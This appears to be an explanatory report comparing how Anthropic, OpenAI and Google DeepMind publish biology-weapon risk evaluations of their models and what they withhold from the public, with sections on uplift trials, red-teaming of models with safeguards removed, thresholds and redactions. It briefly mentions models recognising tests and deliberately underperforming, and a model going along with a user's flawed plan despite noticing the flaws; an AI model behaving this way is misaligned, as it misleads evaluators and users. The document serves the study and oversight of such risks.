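# Public system cards and the fuller biology risk evidence given to government testers

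## What are the public and restricted accounts of a model's biology risk?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release, partly to find out whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. They publish some of what they find and keep the rest internal or share it with a few outside readers, including government testers in the United States and Britain. There is therefore a public account of the risk and a fuller one, which includes any document or data on the same questions that a company shows only to readers it has chosen. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the makers of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, all work this way.

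Most readers find the public account in a system card, the document a company publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and safeguards. Google calls its version a model card, and for Gemini 3 Pro it also published a separate report on severe risks.

The cards refer to a safety framework, a company's standing policy on severe risks. A framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards under the company's own rules. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google in May 2024. The latest published versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Such frameworks later became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's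 RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy research centre GovAI.

Anthropic also issues a risk report every three to six months under the policy it rewrote in February 2026. Whereas a system card accompanies a release, a risk report covers every model Anthropic has deployed to the public and some it uses only internally. It gives the company's reasoning on how much danger remains after the safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic publishes these reports with redactions, and since July 2026 its policy has required it to disclose that each redaction exists.

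### Where the practice began

On 26 July 2023 Anthropic published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, an account of a trial project on biology. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Over six months, Anthropic and leading biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours probing a model through a secure interface, without the monitoring that applied to ordinary users. The company had just joined commitments, announced at the White House five days earlier, that included internal and external security testing for dangers such as biosecurity.

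Anthropic reported in the post that models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level, and that larger models did so more. The help they could give an attacker was probably small but growing fast, and Anthropic thought the risk might become real within two or three years. Changing the training and filtering the model's output reduced the risk. Anthropic withheld the details, which it called "highly sensitive", but briefed government and other AI companies on them.

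In its public post, Anthropic wrote that expert-level answers did not come up often in most of the areas the experts studied, but did in others. It did not name the areas. A list of the topics on which a model gives dependable help would be useful to both safety researchers and attackers. Such a list is an information hazard, the usual term for true information whose spread could help someone cause harm.

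### Uplift and elicitation

Nearly every published claim about biology risk depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with other available resources. For example, a model that repeats a textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives an example of how a company measures uplift, the gap in performance between people who have a model's help and people who don't. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The participants who used Claude Opus 4, the company's strongest model at the time, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical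 errors than the internet-only group.

The uplift was on a written plan, though, which is still far from a weapon. Anthropic's 2024 laboratory trial, which had eight participants and used fairly basic procedures, found no sign of uplift. The participants without Claude also did surprisingly well, so the result is weak evidence either way.

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, more computing power or the removal of refusals. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations from the policy's first year lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though the company judged it unlikely that it had missed much. Readers could not have detected this gap from the scores alone, so a low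 score means little unless they also know how hard the tester tried.

### Each company's biology thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risk, which its system cards label CB-1 (non-novel weapons) and CB-2 (novel weapons). A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts whose knowledge is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of that kind, with consequences comparable to Covid-19 or worse.

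Anthropic rewrote the novel threshold on 26 May 2026. The company now tries to judge whether a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs could use the model instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A threshold it had added in March 2025 concerned whether a model could substantially uplift a moderately resourced state programme. A model can help a capable team without replacing its missing expert. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2, called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and added that without safeguards the model could give well-resourced attackers significant uplift.

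A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives novices with basic relevant training meaningfully more help than the tools of 2021 in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to the right equipment, it could engineer or synthesize a regulated or novel threat from start to finish without human intervention. These definitions date from April 2025 and may be replaced. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new framework was on the way. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still has separate sections for High and Critical biological capabilities.

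Google DeepMind's critical capability level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. A model reaches this level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift, in the company's reference scenarios, to add expected harm "at severe scale". In April 2026 Google introduced a lower, "tracked" level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

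A verdict under one company's wording does not carry over to another's, even though the wordings sound alike. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, with one with only the best AI models of 2023. Google's level also depends on expected harm, so the company has to estimate what attackers would do as well as what the model can do. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google called such estimates highly uncertain because there is so little historical data.

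The companies also differ in what they do when a model crosses a risk threshold. OpenAI's rules require safeguards before the release of a model that reaches High, and if a model reaches Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy included a promise to pause if the required protections were not ready. Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

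### From an internal test to a published sentence

A biology finding starts as scores, transcripts and experts' notes. Google describes the next steps in the most detail. Its staff run "early warning evaluations" based on specific threat scenarios. If the evidence passes an alert threshold, set slightly below the critical level, they assess how close the model is to that level and consult outside experts as needed. If a model has reached the critical level, the company writes a safety case, which argues that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before the model's general release.

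OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Senior management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, subject experts draft each risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's scaling policy, then approve the report. They send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The public receives a redacted copy.

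The published verdict on a model's biology risk can be very short. In the opening summary of the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says in one sentence that the model has CB-1 chemical and biological capabilities but falls short of CB-2. It adds in a second sentence that it holds this view "with some uncertainty". Later pages of a card give more detail, but most people will read and repeat the verdict.

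Such a verdict is partly a policy decision. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, it treated the system as High in biology while stating that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. The rating was a precaution and did not mean that tests had shown the model to be at that level.

### The two government institutes

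The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Britain launched its own AI Safety Institute, also in November 2023, around the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. UK AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff and "priority access to top models".

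Neither institute is a regulator, and both began without legal power to make a company hand over a model or a document. Their access rested on agreements, which give the company a say in what it provides and when. In September 2025 Anthropic still described its work with both, including tests before release, as voluntary. Frontier AI laws, including California's SB 53, have since come into force, but state authorities, not the institutes, enforce SB 53.

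The companies publish some of the institutes' work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on UK AISI's evaluations of the model's alignment and of how well overseers can monitor it.

### Who may see what

A government that "had access" may have been able to use the model, received a fuller document than the public system card, or received the underlying data. It can have one of these without the others. For example, a tester can question a model for weeks without reading the company's own risk analysis, and someone who has read the whole analysis may never have seen a transcript.

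Outside reviewers can get extensive access to a model before its release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, including a variant without biological safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) dates the preliminary findings to 30 October, the final report to 13 November and the model's public release to 17 November. SecureBio published its public summary on 2 December, about two weeks after the release.

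Anthropic's policy goes furthest in sharing documents. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk report, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff get a copy with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, all regular-clearance staff were due the unredacted text, but Anthropic tightened this because some of the material was so sensitive and the company was growing. An outside reviewer reads the report with only the redactions that the law or the company's legal rights require, and comments publicly on the analysis and on whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic must arrange such a review only when a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are also too heavy for a public reader to judge the conclusions properly, so a biology finding alone does not trigger one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review.

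| Reader | Summary | Full document | Raw results | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Yes | Redacted copy at most | Scores the company selects | Released versions, with safeguards |
| Employees | Yes | At Anthropic, unredacted for at least 200 | Staff who run the tests | Internal versions, as their work requires |
| Contracted reviewers | Yes | At Anthropic, nearly complete when a review takes place | Their own; the company's if it agrees | Sometimes before release and without safeguards |
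| CAISI and UK AISI | Yes | If the company agrees | Their own; the company's if it agrees | Before release, by agreement |
| Regulators | Yes | Where the law requires it | Where the law requires it | Where the law requires it |

Google also aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. This may include the design and results of Google's evaluations. The offer would not cover a model whose safeguards Google considers adequate, however capable the model was.

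Public access to the models has also narrowed in biology. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, with almost all biology queries blocked, and it limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to people and organisations it has vetted. The blocks are meant to stop misuse, but they also prevent independent biologists without special access from checking the company's claims by questioning the model.

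## What do the three companies publish about biology?

For their recent flagship models, Anthropic and OpenAI put the biology results in the system card, and Google puts them in a separate safety report. Each company gives the subject ten to twenty pages. The tests differ so much that nobody can rank the companies' models by their published scores. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their models are poor at coming up with new ideas in biology. Anthropic's case that its models cannot yet replace a world-leading specialist depends heavily on this weakness.

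### Anthropic's tests with people

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with the models on 9 June. The card has more than 300 pages, about 19 of them on biological and chemical weapons. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and the biology tests measure what the model can do without those safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions followed on 1 September, and its biology section is about as long. Version 5.2 came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Each card updates the overall assessment in the latest risk report. For the September card, that was Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August.

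An ordinary Claude model would refuse many of the questions in these tests, so participants generally used an earlier version without safeguards. Anthropic noticed that even this version refused or underperformed on a small share of the tasks, but judged that this did not change its conclusions.

Anthropic's panel of biodefence specialists and another from the consultancy Deloitte worked through catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5. The reviewers found it very good at mastering published research and connecting different fields, and two biology experts rated it at least as good as a knowledgeable specialist. They also complained of needlessly complicated designs, overly optimistic plans, and occasional errors that would have ruined a project if nobody had caught them.

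In September Anthropic published the scale its experts use. It runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. The ratings depend a good deal on the rater. Two of the chemistry experts thought Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

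Anthropic also ran an uplift trial on Mythos 5 with five teams of three, each made up of a biologist with a PhD, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but reviewers who stress-tested the plans found critical gaps in every one. The uplift figures are hard to interpret because they are the teams' own estimates, and Anthropic describes no comparison group that worked without the model. A parallel chemistry trial compared seven chemists who used the model with three who used only the internet. The table of tests for Mythos 5.1 lists no team uplift trial.

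The strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might be close to the threshold for novel weapons came from an exercise in protecting crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to write a plan. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts rated two of the generalist teams' plans above all three specialist teams' plans on both scientific quality and feasibility. They estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average.

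Anthropic took the result as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But with only six teams, generalists would take the top two places by luck one time in five even if all the teams were equally good. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1, with two specialist teams and three generalist ones, the specialists came out slightly ahead. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. The two rounds suggest that a generalist with the model can get close to a specialist with the model on this task, but they don't settle whether a modest gap remains.

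For version 5.2, the company used two scenarios with 16 participants each, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blogger's review of the system card (Mowshowitz, 2026), quotes the main results. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one came from a team of phage experts. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Both figures are far below the 72.5 days from June, but the tasks were different, so models have not necessarily become less useful.

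### Anthropic's automated tests

The automated tests are easier to repeat and give exact scores, but some of those scores are less informative than they seem. Three of the tests concern known weapons. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic attributed the 0.77 to shorter answers that skipped small steps the marking scheme gave credit for, and did not think the model had become less capable.

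On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, human experts averaged 0.221 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Anthropic later updated the software that runs the test. Claude Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 with the old software but trailed it by 0.55 to 0.59 with the new. Gaps of a few hundredths between models therefore mean little. The models' lead over the human experts is much larger and holds with both versions.

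The remaining test in this group concerns the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 reached even Anthropic's "low concern" level. Anthropic raised the threshold for "high concern" between the two cards, from success with one of ten target pathogens on every screening method in June to success with all ten in September. It increasingly doubts that the results reflect what would work in a real laboratory, and intends to drop the test.

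Two further tests, both made with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, are relevant to novel weapons. One of them, an RNA design task, has the largest human comparison group in the biology part of either card. Since 2018 Dyno has given it to 57 people from what Anthropic calls the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Each person receives RNA sequences and their scores from an experiment whose nature they do not know. They must work out how sequence relates to score, predict the scores of other sequences, and design new sequences that score as high as possible.

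The people had two to three hours. Each model had eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use. Dyno graded people and models by the same rubric. The grade for prediction was the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the predicted ranking of the sequences matches the true one. The grade for design was the true score of the best new sequence.

Anthropic reports that, on average, Mythos 5 did better than 75% of the people at design and 90% of them at prediction. One of its eight attempts produced a better design than anyone in the human group. Mythos 5.1 also passed both of those marks, and one of its attempts beat the best human at prediction. The averages are a fairer comparison than the best attempts, because eight attempts give a model more chances of a lucky result. The models could not have memorized the answers, because neither the sequences nor the goal of the task has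 been public. Anthropic calls the ability "necessary but insufficient" for designing novel biological sequences, so a high score is only an early warning.

In the second Dyno test, a model receives 1,000 unpublished variants of the shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy and estimates how likely each is to assemble properly. The test has no human comparison group and instead compares models with ESM-2, an existing AI model trained on proteins. Mythos 5 had the highest median score of all the models under all five sets of conditions. Some of these included training data from a different type of the virus, which made several earlier Claude models do worse than they had without it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 led under two of the five sets and was roughly level with the best model under the other three.

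### Anthropic's verdicts

Anthropic treats all these models as having CB-1 capabilities, largely by default. It had not ruled out those capabilities in weaker models, and it would have needed compelling evidence to rate Mythos 5 lower.

The decision on CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, was much closer. The evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached it came from the crop exercise, the virus-shell test and several red-teamers, who reported that the model did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. But the model rarely proposed anything that reviewers considered new, followed the user's framing even when it had noticed flaws in a plan, and missed how errors build up over a long project. Anthropic also could not check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work. The company concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but might already be able to replace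 world-class experts in a few areas. It rated the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low, though higher than for any earlier model.

Mythos 5.1 still had these weaknesses, and its red-teamers found two more. The model sometimes misrepresented the findings of real papers, and it made plans that ignored limits such as available laboratory space. Anthropic notes that its experts used the version without safeguards, in which the weaknesses may be worse than in the final model. If so, the tests understate what Mythos 5.1 can do, and Anthropic says this possibility modestly lowers its confidence.

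For version 5.2 the company again decided against CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but reasonably asks what score would have changed it. Anthropic sets a mark for most of its automated tests, and Mythos 5 passed most of them, but the CB-2 verdict depends on how the company weighs the experts' comments about ideas and judgement, and it has published no rule for doing that.

### OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2

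OpenAI released the GPT-6.2 system card with the model, and the card covers biology and chemistry on pages 7 to 22 of the PDF. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the descriptions of several new tests, including Bio-Probe, which is about predicting the outcomes of experiments.

EUREKA-Bench is OpenAI's internal test of whether a model can invent methods in computational biology. The model gets a prediction problem, for example about protein stability or gene regulation, and has to develop and program a new way to solve it. OpenAI measures how well the method predicts results that the model has not seen, and grades its novelty separately. Without the novelty grade, a model could do well by skilfully applying a standard technique. OpenAI worries that open-ended creativity could lead to dangerous research in unanticipated directions. The test is only indirectly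 related to that risk, since a new way to predict protein stability is still far from a weapon, and OpenAI calls the test exploratory.

In another new test, Sequitur Research measured how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself in a simulation. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check on its first findings. The project would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, all without human guidance once a run had started.

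The simulation relates to the part of OpenAI's Critical level that concerns work without human intervention. It assumes an advanced and well-equipped laboratory, so it is more relevant to a rich organisation than to a lone attacker. A simulation can include only the failures its designers thought of. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying, so any score is hard for an outsider to interpret.

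OpenAI also tried a new kind of red-teaming with two leading experts in pandemic science. The experts gave short, open-ended prompts to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, to imitate an attacker who lacks specialist knowledge and is looking for ideas. In their report, which OpenAI quotes only in part, they judged that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats.

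This agrees with what Anthropic's reviewers found in the Mythos models, and it is more believable because two companies reached the same result with different experts. But Anthropic also found that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and often several rounds of attempts. OpenAI's two experts deliberately prompted like novices, so they probably missed some of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do. Their verdict is therefore better evidence about untrained attackers than about a capable team.

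### OpenAI's biology model

OpenAI gives more detail on its test sets in the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 3 June. The card covers a version of GPT-5.5 with further training in the life sciences. Only vetted organisations can use this model. It still refuses malicious requests, but OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. It also has no automated monitors that block dangerous answers as it writes them. OpenAI relies mainly on vetting customers, supported by monitoring and by security requirements in customer contracts.

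Six tests measure the risk. Two cover laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. The first has 108 questions about commonly published protocols to which the question writers added serious errors. OpenAI made the questions harder by changing them from multiple choice to open-ended. For the second, scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves, with three questions on each. They had to change several steps in any protocol taken from a publication, so that a model could not simply recall the answer. Another two tests, made with the biosecurity firms Gryphon Scientific and SecureBio, cover knowledge relevant to biological threats and troubleshooting in virology.

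The last two tests are about design. In one, the model is given five similar proteins that existing software rates as likely to bind to a target, and has to find the only one that does. It is not told how many bind. A random pick would be right a fifth of the time, and OpenAI proposes 50% as the level for concern. In the other, the model designs DNA sequences that certain proteins will bind strongly, and competes with Ledidi, a free program for the same purpose. Rosalind's win rate was well below the 80% that OpenAI would consider significant.

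Rosalind matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every risk test except virology troubleshooting. OpenAI had expected the lower virology score because it had not specifically trained Rosalind on virology. It had also expected GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses about ten times as much computing power per answer, to do better in some areas. To measure usefulness, OpenAI used a test based on unpublished laboratory data, on which Rosalind scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. Specialised training therefore made a moderate difference on this test, but a general model with more computing power can still outscore the specialised one on questions closer to weapons.

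OpenAI concluded that Rosalind met its threshold for High and fell below Critical. This is a firmer conclusion than it reached for ChatGPT agent, which it rated High only as a precaution. OpenAI has not published a rule for turning the six results into a level, just as Anthropic has not published one for its verdicts.

In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applied the High level to a whole family of three general models, including the smallest and cheapest. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an outside evaluation of Sol, the largest. SecureBio compared Sol's answers with those of PhD-level experts, gave it longer tasks such as programming a laboratory robot, and had its own scientists question a version without safeguards. On three of four knowledge tests, Sol beat every model SecureBio had tested before. The High rating is becoming less useful for telling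 OpenAI's models apart, since even the cheapest model has it, so readers most need to know how far a new model is from Critical.

### Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced its approach to the safety of Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October in a blog post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The biology assessment is in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), also dated October, as part of a chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (pages 21 to 31). Because the four kinds of weapon share about ten pages, biology probably gets less room than in the other two companies' cards.

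About half of the chapter is an assessment of Argon against Google's critical capability level. A page on threat modelling, which means working out who might misuse a model and how, precedes this assessment. Google then assesses Argon against the lower "tracked" level. The next parts cover additional static evaluations, which are usually fixed sets of questions, and independent testing by outsiders. The conclusion is on page 31.

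This order follows Google's rules more closely than Anthropic's cards follow Anthropic's rules. Google describes the threat and then takes each level in turn, so a reader can see which evidence belongs to which decision. Anthropic sorts its evidence mainly by type, putting tests with people before automated tests, and discusses the thresholds at the end. The automated tests have separate headings for CB-1 and CB-2, but the tests with people, which Anthropic weighed most heavily for Mythos 5, count towards both.

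In its weapons chapter, Google also discusses whether the model recognised that it was being tested and whether it deliberately underperformed. Either would make the results unreliable. In its June card, Anthropic covers the same problem in the alignment chapter, about 160 pages after the biology results, with a brief pointer from the biology part. Readers who want to know how far to trust a low score will find the discussion more easily in Google's report.

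Google changed its report format within a year. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) covered the severe risks named in the company's framework, such as weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Argon report also covers training, safeguards during use, monitoring after launch and access for trusted users. Putting the dangers and the protections in one document helps readers, because a company may release a dangerous model if it considers the safeguards good enough.

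On 28 October, Kavukcuoglu introduced Carbon in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) as Google's strongest model, a position Argon had held only briefly. Carbon became generally available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). A biology assessment can therefore describe a company's second-best model within weeks after the assessment is published. The same happened at Anthropic, which replaced its most capable public model twice between June and November.

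### The three formats compared

The documents can also change after publication. Anthropic revised its June card twice in the first 16 days, partly to credit one of the organisations behind the virology test. OpenAI (2026) added material on alignment and a new product, but not on biology, to its GPT-6 Astra card in September. Anyone who quotes a score from a card should therefore note the version's date.

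All three companies use outside testers, but the biology testers that Anthropic and OpenAI name are mostly contractors and specialist organisations. The biology parts of Anthropic's June and September cards mention no tests by CAISI or UK AISI, though the June card includes work by UK AISI on cybersecurity and alignment. In the Rosalind card, OpenAI mentions governments as customers, with a special access route for public bodies that work on biodefence and public health.

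| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the biology results are | System cards for Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | System card for GPT-6.2; separate card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Safety and security report for Gemini 4 Argon |
| Publication in 2026 | June, September and November, with each release | 17 November, on the day of release; Rosalind on 3 June | October |
| Length of the biology part | About 19 pages in June and in September, with chemistry | About 16 pages for GPT-6.2, with chemistry | About 10 pages, with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons |
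| Main kinds of test | Expert red-teaming, team exercises, automated tasks | Automated tasks, simulated laboratory work, expert red-teaming | Assessments against two capability levels, static evaluations, outside testing |
| Human comparisons | 57 people on the RNA task; virology experts; specialist against generalist teams | PhD-level experts in SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol | Reference scenarios for attackers with low to medium resources |
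| Levels | CB-1 and CB-2 | High and Critical | Tracked and critical |
| Outside contributors in biology | Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, Dyno Therapeutics, SecureBio | Sequitur Research, SecureBio, two pandemic experts | Independent testers, in a section of their own |

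## What do the public documents leave out?

A company can leave something out of a public document by cutting a passage and marking the gap, by publishing a result without enough of the method for readers to judge it, or by never mentioning a test or an incident. Outsiders can count the marked gaps. To count missing details of method, they need a list of what a good account contains, and people can reasonably disagree about that list. They can't count the tests a company never mentions, because they don't know how many it ran.

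The number of marked redactions in a document is a poor measure of secrecy, because one mark may replace a single number or several pages. By that count, a company that marks every cut will also look more secretive than one that removes the same material without saying so.

### Marked gaps in two Anthropic documents

In May 2025 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under its "ASL-3" protections, a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the safeguards against misuse were good enough. Anthropic explains in a note at the front that the internal version has more detail on sensitive matters such as proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses that staff were still refining. Anthropic did not mark the cuts in the text, so a reader cannot tell how many there are or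 the reason for each.

Anthropic acknowledges two of the omissions in an appendix that goes through the seven criteria its policy then set for these safeguards. One criterion is a convincing analysis of who might misuse the model and how. The whole entry for it is "Details of our threat models are internal only", and Anthropic gives no reason. Another criterion concerns models that run on a partner company's systems. Anthropic writes that it has documented how it meets this criterion but will not share the documents because they are confidential.

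The missing threat models are the more serious gap. Anthropic's argument assumes that an attacker without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards would give less protection if one short conversation were enough. The public documents state the assumption and name some of the organisations Anthropic consulted, but they leave out the analysis behind it, so readers cannot check the argument's main premise.

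By February 2026, Anthropic had begun marking each redaction, though its policy did not yet require this. Its risk report from that month has ten marked redactions in the parts on safeguards and overall risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

| Part of the risk report | Subject of the surrounding text | What is missing | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls | How Anthropic vets users who are exempt from its filters | Some content | Public safety |
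| Access controls | Exemptions for a few hundred other users | Some content | Public safety |
| Bug bounty | Payments to outsiders who find weaknesses | Some content | Public safety |
| Threat intelligence | Watching for leaks and illicit sales | Some content | Public safety |
| Section 4.5.2.8 | Unknown | The whole section and its title | Public safety |
| Recent changes to safeguards | New criteria for exemptions | Some content | Public safety |
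| Recent changes to safeguards | Unknown | One whole item | None |
| Overall risk | Weaknesses that testers found | Some content | Public safety |
| Overall risk | Theft and wider spread of a model | Some content | Public safety |
| Overall risk | Unknown | One whole threat scenario | None |

The total is ten if one counts places and eight if one counts marks, because one footnote covers three places. Anthropic also removed an entire appendix for public safety and cut part of its description of how it protects models against theft. It cites intellectual property only once in the appendices, in a passage that compares Claude Opus 4.6 with its predecessor.

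All ten marked redactions concern the protections. Anthropic marked none in the capability results for known weapons or in the chapter on novel weapons, so the marked redactions do not explain any difficulty readers have in interpreting the test results.

In its 2025 document, Anthropic listed seven ways an attacker might get sustained help from a model. In 2026 it listed eight, with one redacted, and the seven readable ones match the earlier list. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic thought of the hidden scenario after May 2025 or cut it from the earlier document without a mark. The 2026 mark is still useful because it shows readers that an eighth scenario exists, and an outside reviewer can ask to see it.

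### Scores that readers cannot interpret

The unredacted results also have gaps. Anthropic's February risk report gives the average scores from its weapons-planning trial, which were 63% (±13 points) with Claude Opus 4 and 25% with only the internet. The ratio was 2.53, below the 2.8 threshold Anthropic had set.

Anthropic does not explain in the results table what the 13 points represent. If they mark a plausible range, the true score could be from 50% to 76%, and the ratio from 2.0 to about 3.0. The threshold lies within that range of ratios, even without counting uncertainty about the internet-only group, so Opus 4 may have been on either side of it. The uncertainty did not affect the decision in this case, because Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway.

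In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, noticed another puzzle in the original system card. Anthropic would see "significant additional risk" at five times the internet-only score, which was 25%, so the threshold would be 125%. That could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic had published neither the range of possible scores nor the grading rubric.

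The risk report's results on novel weapons are just as uneven. In one trial, experts with PhDs tried to write a protocol for a difficult virology task. Their protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic had decided that 1.8 or more would rule out the dangerous ability, so readers can see that the result was well past the threshold. In another trial, experts wrote reports on new biological methods. Anthropic says in its summary that some examples worried some of the experts but none worried all of them. The summary omits the number of experts, the number of examples and how many examples caused concern, so readers can't tell whether only a few experts were worried or nearly all of them.

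Anthropic also says it deliberately removed some material from the model's training data, which made the model somewhat weaker in these tests. This disclosure is useful, but readers cannot correct for the effect without an estimate of its size.

### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for what companies should report about such tests. Eight researchers wrote it, one independent and the others from GovAI, SecureBio, Stanford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They drew up the criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The name stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", and "model report" is their term for system cards and similar documents.

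The criteria cover each test from its purpose to the company's conclusion. A company should explain which ability and kind of attacker the test is about, what score would show that the model has or lacks the ability, and what a typical question looks like. It should say how many questions there were, how it scored the answers, and what qualifications the writers of the answer key had. It should identify the model version, the active safeguards, and the elicitation methods. It should report the results as an average or maximum, with the uncertainty, the number of runs, and a comparison, preferably with human experts.

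Five more criteria apply to the document as a whole. The company should connect its evidence to its verdict and state what evidence would have led to a different one. It should predict how models will perform in the near future. It should also disclose how long its staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they had any important disagreements about them, neither of which outsiders could work out from test scores.

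A grader gives each criterion one point, half a point or nothing. For example, a company earns half a point for stating who its human graders were and what qualifications they had, and the full point if it also states how many there were and how it recruited them.

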